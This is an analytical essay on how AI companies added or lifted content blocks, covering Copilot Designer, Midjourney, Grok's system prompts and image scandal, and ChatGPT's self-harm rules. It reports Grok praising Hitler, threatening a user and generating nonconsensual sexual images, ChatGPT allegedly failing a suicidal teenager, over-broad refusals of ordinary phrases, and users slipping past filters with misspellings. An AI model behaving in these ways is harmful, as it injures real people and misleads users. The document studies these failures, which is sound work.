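OpenAI's name filter checked what ChatGPT wrote, while Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, also checked what users typed. In March 2024 it began refusing innocent phrases such as "pro choice". Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had been warning the company about the tool for months. His letters and an internal post, collected in his *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), make this the only one of these cases with a dated private warning about a particular phrase. Microsoft blocked that phrase only after the press took an interest.

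Copilot Designer, earlier called Bing Image Creator, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to make pictures from written descriptions. Jones, who did not work on the product, tested it in his spare time.

### Jones's warnings

On 1 December 2023 Jones told Microsoft he had found a way round DALL-E 3's safety filters. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt expose DALL-E 3 safety problem*, Microsoft's security staff replied that the problem didn't seem to threaten the company's own network or accounts, suggested he tell OpenAI, and closed the case the same day. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted, and he deleted it. Jones says the lawyers never explained why.

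In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on Twitter. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft's tool to make such images of celebrities. Microsoft changed the tool within days, including by filtering prompts more strongly, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Press coverage triggered the stronger filtering, but it was aimed at a serious harm to a real person.

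Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general on 30 January. Microsoft responded that it had investigated his December report and that his technique did not get past the filters in any of its image products. OpenAI also said the technique did not bypass its safety systems. If both companies were right, there was no bypass to fix, and the three months between the December report and the March blocks overstate Microsoft's delay, because the blocks dealt with a different fault.

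Jones had described that fault by 14 February. In a post to an internal channel for senior leaders, he wrote that the prompt "pro choice" routinely produced alarming images, and that "car accident" had produced one of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. He wrote that the tool would also draw endless teenagers with assault rifles, a problem he said he had already reported. The post had more than 70,000 views by early March. Jones also met managers responsible for Copilot Designer, one of whom told him that the company's Office of Responsible AI did not forward them reports about their products. This might explain why the team missed his earlier reports, but it is hard to believe that nobody on the team saw the post.

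On 6 March Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. He asked for warnings in the product and an adult rating for its Android app, which was rated suitable for everyone. CNBC reported on the letters and the images the same day. His prompts still worked then, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), but by 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of them.

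Three weeks is not long to repair an image model, and Microsoft may have been working on a repair since February. But in March it blocked some phrases, which it evidently could do within two days. This is good evidence that the private warning was not enough to make Microsoft act. It doesn't show whether the company feared the regulator or bad publicity, because Jones's letter and the CNBC report came out together.

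Microsoft may also have ignored the artist Josh McDuffie, who found prompts that produced images of politicians' mutilated heads. He said he had been reporting the problem for weeks without a reply.

### What the March blocks covered

| Prompt or subject | In Jones's post of 14 February? | After the press report |
|---|---|---|
| "pro choice" | Yes | Blocked |
| "pro life" | No | Blocked |
| "four twenty", slang for cannabis | No | Blocked |
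| Teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles | Yes | Refused |
| "car accident" | Yes | Still produced violent images |
| Disney characters | No | Still available |

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that Microsoft also blocked the misspelling "pro choce". Either Microsoft anticipated the misspelling or its filter did not need an exact match. Stuff's *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024) confirmed on 11 March that the three correctly spelled phrases were blocked.

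Microsoft's system refused prompts in two ways. When a prompt contained a blocked phrase, the system displayed a notice that it had automatically flagged the prompt. When asked for images of teenage assassins, it apologized in the first person, citing "my ethical principles" and Microsoft's policies. The notice appears to come from a filter and the apology from the chatbot's training or instructions, though outsiders could not confirm either.

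CNBC described demons and monsters in the images connected with abortion rights. The model had added these unprompted, since a person who typed "pro choice" had not asked for anything violent. Blocking the phrase hid this fault from users but left it in the model. It also stopped campaigners on either side of the abortion debate from using the obvious words to make a poster. Microsoft warned that repeated violations could lead to suspension, so users risked losing access because of what its model did with an ordinary phrase.

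Both companies must have known about the general problem. When OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in October 2023, it disclosed that harmless prompts sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already had safeguards against many of the problems he had found (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right, Microsoft had a weaker excuse for blocking individual phrases than GitHub had in 2021, when nobody had a ready-made way to detect biased code.

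The treatment of "car accident" is harder to explain. Microsoft left the term available even though Jones used it as his main example in the letter to the regulator and the Associated Press quoted it. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* says CNBC could still use it to generate bodies with mutated faces. CNBC also got images of women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars when it tried "automobile accident". Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* found that the tool refused "automobile accident" on its own but produced crash images, without the women, when asked in a full sentence.

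If Microsoft had simply blocked every phrase in the news, it would have blocked "car accident" first. It may have worried more about offending people over abortion in an election year, or decided that too many users had good reasons to draw a crash. Harm doesn't explain the choice any better, since a picture of a sexualised crash victim is hardly less harmful than one of someone smoking cannabis.

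Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls to strengthen its filters and "mitigate misuse". Misuse is a good description of the Taylor Swift images, but not of typing "pro choice". In Windows Central's view, Microsoft often adjusted these safeguards only after images had made headlines.

### Disney and Julius Caesar

A few months earlier, the same tool had blocked a word after a complaint from Disney. In November 2023 people were using it to make film posters of their dogs in the style of Disney and Pixar, with a convincing Disney logo. Microsoft then blocked the word "Disney", according to PetaPixel's *Microsoft AI Image Generator Blocks ‘Disney’ After Viral Movie Poster Trend* (2023). The Financial Times quoted someone familiar with Disney's approach as saying that the company had reported concerns about its intellectual property.

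The dog posters were harmless and popular. The month before, posters for an imaginary Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust had gone viral, according to 404 Media's *Bing AI generated Disney logos*, but no block on "Disney" is known to have followed. Liability explains the timing of the block better than harm does, and better than embarrassment, since the Hitler posters were much worse publicity. Cartoon Brew's *Disney Asked Microsoft To Prevent AI Users From Infringing Its Trademarks* reports that Microsoft said artists, celebrities and organisations could ask it to limit images associated with their names, a policy that favours those who complain, as with the names in ChatGPT.

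The protection did not last. When a 404 Media reporter tried "Disney", the tool blocked the prompt, but a few minutes later "Disney logo" produced perfect copies. In March 2024, CNBC could still make the tool draw Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings.

Blocks in this tool could also appear without any known incident. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that in September 2023 it refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar", "Aurelius" and the much more violent emperors Caligula and Nero. Microsoft replied that it might block prompts "that could be harmful even if not perceived that way". If Marcus Aurelius had been in the news that week, outsiders would probably have called the block reactive. The March 2024 blocks are much less likely to be a coincidence, because Jones had named one of the phrases beforehand and several publications found the same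 phrases blocked.

### Midjourney's presidents

Midjourney's image generator, which people mostly used through the chat service Discord, opened to the public in July 2022. By August the company had banned images of Xi Jinping while still allowing fake pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. The Washington Post reported the rule in spring 2023, and PetaPixel tested it in *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). Midjourney drew Biden surrounded by Disney characters, but the same prompt with "President Xi" returned a message that the phrase was banned.

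The company's founder, David Holz, had explained the rule to users on Discord by writing, "We just want to minimize drama." According to Fox News' *AI image generator Midjourney bans deepfakes China Xi Jinping minimize drama*, he said the company had allowed the images at first and then banned them because of abuse by users. The ban was therefore reactive, but it came months before the press noticed it, and the bad publicity that followed was about the ban itself.

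Holz also argued that it was good for the world if people in China could use Midjourney, and that satire by "random people" elsewhere added very little. He wrote that political satire would at some point "endanger people in china from using the service". This could mean that Chinese users would be punished or that they would lose access. The second reading fits the rule better, because the ban applied to users everywhere. A picture of Xi made in Ohio puts nobody in Shanghai at obvious risk of arrest, but it could give the Chinese government a reason to block Midjourney. Midjourney also allowed images of Putin, although Russians can get into trouble for mocking him.

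If access was the concern, the motive was partly commercial and partly a sincere belief that access would do good. Like YY's blocking of references to rival apps, the ban does not fit neatly under harm, embarrassment or liability. Holz wanted to avoid "drama", which is close to embarrassment, but he told users why the rule existed.

He would not publish the rest of the list. Techdirt mentions restrictions on "Afghanistan" and, after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest went viral in March 2023, on some depictions of arrests. The arrest restriction did not cover other fake images that could have misled voters just as well, such as a photograph of Trump in hospital, and users could still include his name in prompts for another year.

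Midjourney began blocking images of Biden and Trump in March 2024. O'Brien (2024) reports in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* that the Associated Press asked for "Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach" on March 13 and got a warning about a banned prompt. Prompts such as "joe biden eating ice cream" had worked late the previous week. Earlier that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published tests in which four image generators produced election disinformation 41% of the time, with Midjourney the worst at 65%. Midjourney was also the only maker of a leading image generator that had not joined an industry pact against deceptive election images that February.

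Election disinformation is a real harm, but the block's timing is just as consistent with avoiding embarrassment. Holz told users that he didn't care about political speech and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. He described the block as temporary, which makes sense if its purpose was to protect an election. The block also spared a company with 11 employees from deciding which pictures of the candidates were misleading. Nover, in *Midjourney quiets down politics*, saw it mainly as an easy way to avoid decisions like these.

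The block worked badly. In June, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reported that Midjourney still produced misleading images in half of the Center's tests involving Biden and Trump. A company trying to prevent disinformation would want to fix that, but a small one might have lacked the staff. No similar test measured how well the older ban on Xi worked, although PetaPixel saw some users evade it by rearranging their prompts.

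### "Microslop"

In early 2026 Microsoft blocked the word "Microslop", an insulting nickname for the company, on the official Discord server for Copilot, its AI assistant. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output. TechRadar's *Microsoft gets heavy handed on Copilot Discord server* traces the nickname to a comment about AI that Microsoft's chief executive made that January. Around the beginning of March, users found that they could not post the word and received an automatic notice that the phrase was "inappropriate".

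This filter applied to messages between people in a chat room, and nothing suggests that Microsoft changed what Copilot could say. The case is still useful for the mockery test because the nickname was harmless.

Microsoft said it had added temporary filters for certain terms because spammers had been flooding its Discord server with "walls of text", according to a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Bans Term ‘Microslop’ From Official Discord Server*. Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop bans the word on its Discord* (2026) adds that "Microslop" was one of several phrases Microsoft had blocked and that the company did not intend the block to be permanent.

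The blocked word was an insult to Microsoft, which ran the server, so embarrassment looks at least as likely a reason for the block as spam. The flood that journalists described came after users discovered the filter. The notice also objected to the phrase, although Microsoft may have used one notice for every blocked term. Still, blocking a word that keeps appearing in spam is ordinary moderation, and outsiders who arrived later could not see what the server had looked like before. Dated copies of the earlier spam would settle the question.

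Users soon got round the filter. TechSpot's *Microsoft blocks word Microslop Copilot Discord server melts* reports that "Microsl0p" and "Micr0slop", both spelled with a zero, went through, so the filter was probably matching exact words. Screenshots had been spreading on X since 1 March, and more people joined in to see what they could post. Microsoft then closed parts of the server and hid its message history. The insult became international technology news, and Techdirt's *Microsoft Locks Down Discord Server* called the episode a case of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

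Microsoft soon allowed the word again. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word “Microslop”* found it unblocked after the first report, while users were still flooding the server with other material, some of it obscene. In PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server*, the reporter also saw people posting it freely. Microsoft may have lifted the filter quickly because it was meant to be temporary, as the company claimed, or because the ban was drawing ridicule.

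Yet WinFuture's *Microslop* (2026) presented the word's return as news on 24 September, and PCWPlus' *A Streisand-effektus* did the same two days later. A search of the server that day found more than 200 uses. Microsoft may have restored the filter after March, which would make the spam explanation less convincing. More likely, both publications noticed a change that was already six months old.

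## Grok's changing instructions and image limits, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft called its "Microslop" filter temporary, but outsiders had no record of changes to check that claim against. A partial record exists for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. Much of Grok's output is also public, because anyone on X, the social network Musk owns, can tag Grok's account in a post and get a reply in the same thread.

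Three scandals over Grok's text in 2025 hurt xAI's reputation more than they hurt particular people. Around January 2026, Grok made sexualised pictures of real people, including children, on a huge scale. If harm drove xAI's rules, the pictures should have brought a faster and broader response than the text did.

| Incident | Change | Time between | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users find an instruction shielding Musk and Donald Trump, 22–23 February 2025 | xAI removes it | About a day | Two named men |
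| "White genocide" replies, 14 May 2025 | xAI removes an instruction | Hours | One political topic |
| The same replies | xAI promises to publish prompts and review edits | One or two days | All prompt edits |
| Antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 | xAI pauses replies, removes a line and announces a ban on hate speech | Same day | General rules |
| Grok looks up Musk's opinions and gives its surname as "Hitler", 10–13 July 2025 | xAI adds two instructions, 15 July | Two to five days | One names Musk; the other covers Grok's identity in general |
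| First press report of Grok undressing women on X, May 2025 | No known limit until January 2026 | About eight months | None |
| Flood of sexualised pictures from late December 2025 | Only paying users can make images, by 12 January 2026 | Under three weeks | Who could ask, not what for |
| The same flood | X restricts intimate images of real people, by 15 January 2026 | About three weeks | A general category |

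### Musk, Trump and South Africa

In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation, and the reasoning it displayed before answering mentioned an order not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. Fortune (2025) quotes the instruction as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked for approval. He also said that Musk was not involved, according to Latin Times.

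This blocklist covered only two people, the company's owner and his political ally. A rule meant to stop Grok from defaming people would have covered everyone it might wrongly accuse. Embarrassment explains the instruction best, even if the employee was only guessing what the company would want. No particular incident is known to have prompted it, so only its removal was clearly reactive. The company lifted the block because of publicity, as OpenAI did with David Mayer's name in ChatGPT.

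In the May incident, Grok raised a topic instead of blocking it. For a few hours on 14 May, it kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one such reply was to a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement did not quote the instruction or name the topic.

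xAI did not respond with a new rule about South Africa. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, require a review of every edit and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also promised a changelog, as *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* notes. These remedies were broad, but they dealt with how an edit got into the prompt and not with what Grok might write. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll that week, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

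### The posts of July 2025

Two months later xAI made the damaging changes itself. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, it added several lines to Grok's published prompts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Late on Monday, Pacific time, xAI also updated code that ran before the bot on X produced its replies.

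On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also posted graphic sexual threats against a user, according to Field's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line and announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

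The ban on hate speech was the broadest of xAI's responses to the text incidents. It appears to have been a filter on Grok's replies, perhaps a moderation classifier, but xAI did not explain how it worked. The speed of the response does not show why xAI acted, because it had three possible reasons to act quickly. The posts threatened a real person and spread hatred of Jews, they caused international embarrassment, and governments were getting involved. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative, and Grok's remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

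The deleted line was back within a week. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI had released on 9 July. xAI had meanwhile blamed the behaviour on three other lines, so the reversal may not have been the public relations move it looks like. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's account of experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. One of the three lines said "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two told Grok to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. xAI said that together they made Grok go along with hateful posts in the threads it was answering.

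If that account is right, xAI had some reason to restore the published line. But the two lines about political correctness are so similar that a cautious company would have left both out.

xAI added two more instructions on 15 July. Users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a subject such as Israel. The $300-a-month version had also given its surname as "Hitler", after finding coverage of the previous week's posts. Willison (2025) quotes both remedies. The first said that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It named the subject of the incident, and Grok could still have copied the opinions of any other celebrity.

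The second instruction was much broader. xAI told Grok that, for questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". xAI later added the words "even when asked". Taken literally, this also means Grok should disregard news reports about its own misconduct. The bad answer about a surname was a real fault that xAI would probably have fixed anyway, but the rule restricts far more than that answer.

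### What the published prompts left out

xAI's GitHub page shows the exact wording of each published edit and when xAI posted it. Without this record, outsiders might never have known that the "politically incorrect" line had come back. It also helps people connect edits with answers. The Decoder describes a New York Times analysis of Grok's political shift that July. On 8 July Grok said there were potentially infinite genders. By 11 July, after xAI had told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff".

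But the published record was misleading about the worst incident. Willison first guessed, reasonably, that the published lines about biased media and political incorrectness had caused the antisemitic posts. xAI later blamed an instruction that had never appeared in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, so nobody outside the company could be sure that the published prompt was the one Grok was using. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison suggested publishing the prompts automatically whenever xAI put a new version into use.

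Prompts also don't show how a model was trained. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt edit could explain the July posts, because small wording changes don't make other companies' models produce Nazi rhetoric. Even if an edit did trigger the posts, xAI's training or safeguards must have left Grok unusually prone to writing them. Filters on replies don't appear in the prompts either, so xAI could have strengthened, weakened or dropped the hate speech ban since then without outsiders knowing.

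In July 2026 xAI released the code of Grok Build, its coding tool, including the system prompt. Willison found that the release was a single snapshot, with no earlier versions to compare.

### Sexualised pictures of real people

In May 2025, 404 Media ran a headline saying that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). That December, xAI gave all users image generation and editing, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Users could then reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the thread.

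Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this was worse than earlier tools. A person making such a picture used to have to find the software, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and publish it. Grok reduced these steps to one public request.

Estimates of the scale count different things. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These figures don't count victims, because a person in a swimsuit may be invented or may have asked for the picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made millions of sexualised images of real people. Linking to the Center's research, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break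 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Even if these figures are several times too high, the images harmed far more people than the text incidents did.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X first responded publicly by warning users of consequences for using Grok to make illegal content. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January. By the time Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, xAI had limited image generation to paying users. In a statement quoted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" that people could still make the sexualised images if they paid, and reminded xAI that Britain could block the service.

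India sent X a formal notice, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had stopped people from using the Grok account to create intimate images.

A slower response to pictures is partly excusable. Deleting a line from a prompt takes minutes, while it takes longer to build a filter that can recognise a real person and judge whether an edit sexualises them. Grok's safety team was also small, with two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle. But xAI had earlier switched off Grok's replies while it investigated why Grok was praising Hitler. It could have switched off image editing on X just as quickly, and instead left the feature on for subscribers.

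### Whether the limits held

The best independent measurement began about a month after X announced its restriction. Fontana and colleagues repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and collected about two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041. A vision model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, about 3% of the conversations with images.

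In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those may have been consensual. Most of the rest appear not to have been, judging by the wording of the requests. The daily share rose and fell, once reaching slightly above 6%, but the requests never stopped.

This shows that the limits did not block every prohibited image, but not how much they helped, because the researchers had no sample from before January. Their 3% also can't be compared with AI Forensics' 53%, because the researchers counted only pictures that sexualised a real person at a user's request. They could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images for breaking its rules. They also saw only public replies.

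Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear. Users much more often asked Grok to make clothing more revealing (60.4%) or to put someone in a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit (54.1%), and some asked for sheer or transparent fabric (14.7%). After weeks of headlines about bikinis, X may have blocked swimwear requests but not their variants, or swimwear requests may never have been as common as the coverage implied. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, which identified substitute words that people used to get past the safeguards.

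Nine users accounted for 20.3% of these cases, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for more than half. X could have stopped many cases without a better filter by suspending a few persistent accounts, at least until their owners opened new ones.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about the limits, because the material may have been created before they took effect.

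### Injuries, press coverage or penalties

xAI took hours or days to act on the text incidents and weeks to act on the pictures, although it could have paused both. The number of people injured plainly did not determine how quickly it acted. Press coverage alone did not either, since the May 2025 report led to no known limit. But that report was one article in a specialist outlet, while the January coverage was worldwide and came as regulators got involved. The order of events in January can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of the regulators.

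xAI may also have found sexual images less embarrassing than most companies would. It had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", as Rankin reports, and it sold a "spicy" mode for making pictures. Material that would humiliate Microsoft was close to a selling point for xAI until governments objected.

The placement of the limits is some evidence that they were a response to legal liability. Virginia's attorney general alleges that people could still make nonconsensual images in Grok's separate app and on its website after X announced the January restriction. Images made there can harm their subjects just as much, but British law treated the two products differently. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images.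 However, the images were publicly visible on Grok's X account, so a company worried about embarrassment would also have started there. British law also can't be the whole explanation, because other countries' laws could still apply to the app.

A less publicised problem gives a cleaner comparison. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to restrict. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom raised the problem with X, which made changes immediately. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Shane Jones had no such power at Microsoft, where his private warnings had not been enough to get "pro choice" blocked. The fix at X concerned age checks, not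 Grok, and was probably much easier than filtering images, but it still shows the company acting quickly on a harm to children under pressure from a regulator rather than the press.

By mid-2026 the dispute was about who was responsible for the images. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was also being sued by plaintiffs who held the company responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that later that month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok.

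The regulators have been slower than the company. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle notes that X has filed three annual risk reports under EU law and that none of them assessed Grok.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, along with X and SpaceX. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and its evidence includes Grok's published prompts. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. xAI began publishing its prompts to repair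 its reputation after the "white genocide" replies. Virginia's use of them in court gives other companies a reason to keep theirs private.

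## Limits on self-harm and on talk with minors, 2025 to 2026

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they quote three versions of the company's published rules on self-harm to argue that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before he died.

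Rules on self-harm are the most likely to be driven by harm rather than public embarrassment, because a bad answer can contribute to a death. Rules on how chatbots talk to children are nearly as likely to be. In 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, all changed their rules on talking to children.

| Company | When it knew or could have known | When the danger became public | When the rules changed |
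|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From December 2024, if its systems flagged Raine's messages as his parents allege; by early August 2025, from its own tests | 26 August 2025, with the lawsuit | September and October 2025 |
| Meta | When its staff approved the rules, some time before August 2025 | August 2025, in a Reuters report | That month, after Reuters asked questions |
| Character.AI | By the first family lawsuits, about late 2024 | With those lawsuits | 25 November 2025 |

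### What OpenAI knew

Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. If these figures are right, OpenAI could have known he was at risk because its tool flagged the right conversations, though the scores don't show that anyone there read the messages. The tool also had serious gaps. According to the complaint, it gave a self-harm score of zero to a photograph that Raine uploaded hours before he died.

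OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company's lawyers told the court in November that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. This doesn't contradict the parents' account, since a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to seek help and still give dangerous answers in between.

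The evidence that OpenAI knew about the general weakness is firmer. In early August 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The complaint cites test results that OpenAI published on 7 August. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns, and Raine's conversations were long. These results show that OpenAI knew of the problem at least 19 days before the lawsuit, but not whether it knew in April.

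### Three versions of one rule

The parents say OpenAI kept weakening its rule on self-harm. From July 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024 OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec, which required ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. Copyrighted material stayed on the list, which the parents see as evidence of what the company cared about.

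The parents have a point about copyright. OpenAI refused outright where a publisher might sue and was more flexible where the person at risk was a user, as the liability account would predict. But the 2022 rule was narrower than they claim. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and people who say they feel suicidal are not necessarily asking for such content. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. ChatGPT had therefore probably stopped giving flat refusals long before May 2024.

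The February 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the transcripts in the complaint are representative, ChatGPT broke that rule repeatedly. A stricter rule would have helped only if ChatGPT had followed it better.

### What changed after the lawsuit

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on the day the Raines sued. The company said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. It admitted that its safeguards could weaken as conversations grew longer, and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

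The post also announced parental controls. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised them within a month and said that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released the controls in September. The Raines call them superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on, and say that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. By February 2026, parents were receiving safety notifications, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

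OpenAI changed how the model responds, adjusted the point at which a classifier blocks an answer, and gave parents some oversight, but none of these measures barred a topic. By contrast, its earlier filter on Brian Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from mentioning him.

The plans also covered risks other than suicide. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. It wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous, whereas the existing model might have reinforced the user's belief. On the variants test, this is good evidence for the harm account, although the press had already reported on users with delusions.

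OpenAI has published several measurements of the changes. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. According to The Decoder, the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

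A score of 91% means that about one test answer in eleven still fell short. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. That is hundreds of thousands of people, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, summaries of earlier warning signs. Its safe-response score rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that the improvement did not come from over-blocking. But all these figures measure the quality of answers, not whether fewer people came to harm.

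In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional ChatGPT feature that lets adults name a friend or relative. The company may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

### Whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide

The Raines want OpenAI to return to refusing outright to discuss self-harm. They argue that its failure to do so shows that its other reforms are public relations. The usual objection is that a refusal can leave people without help when they ask for it, and some of them may have told nobody else.

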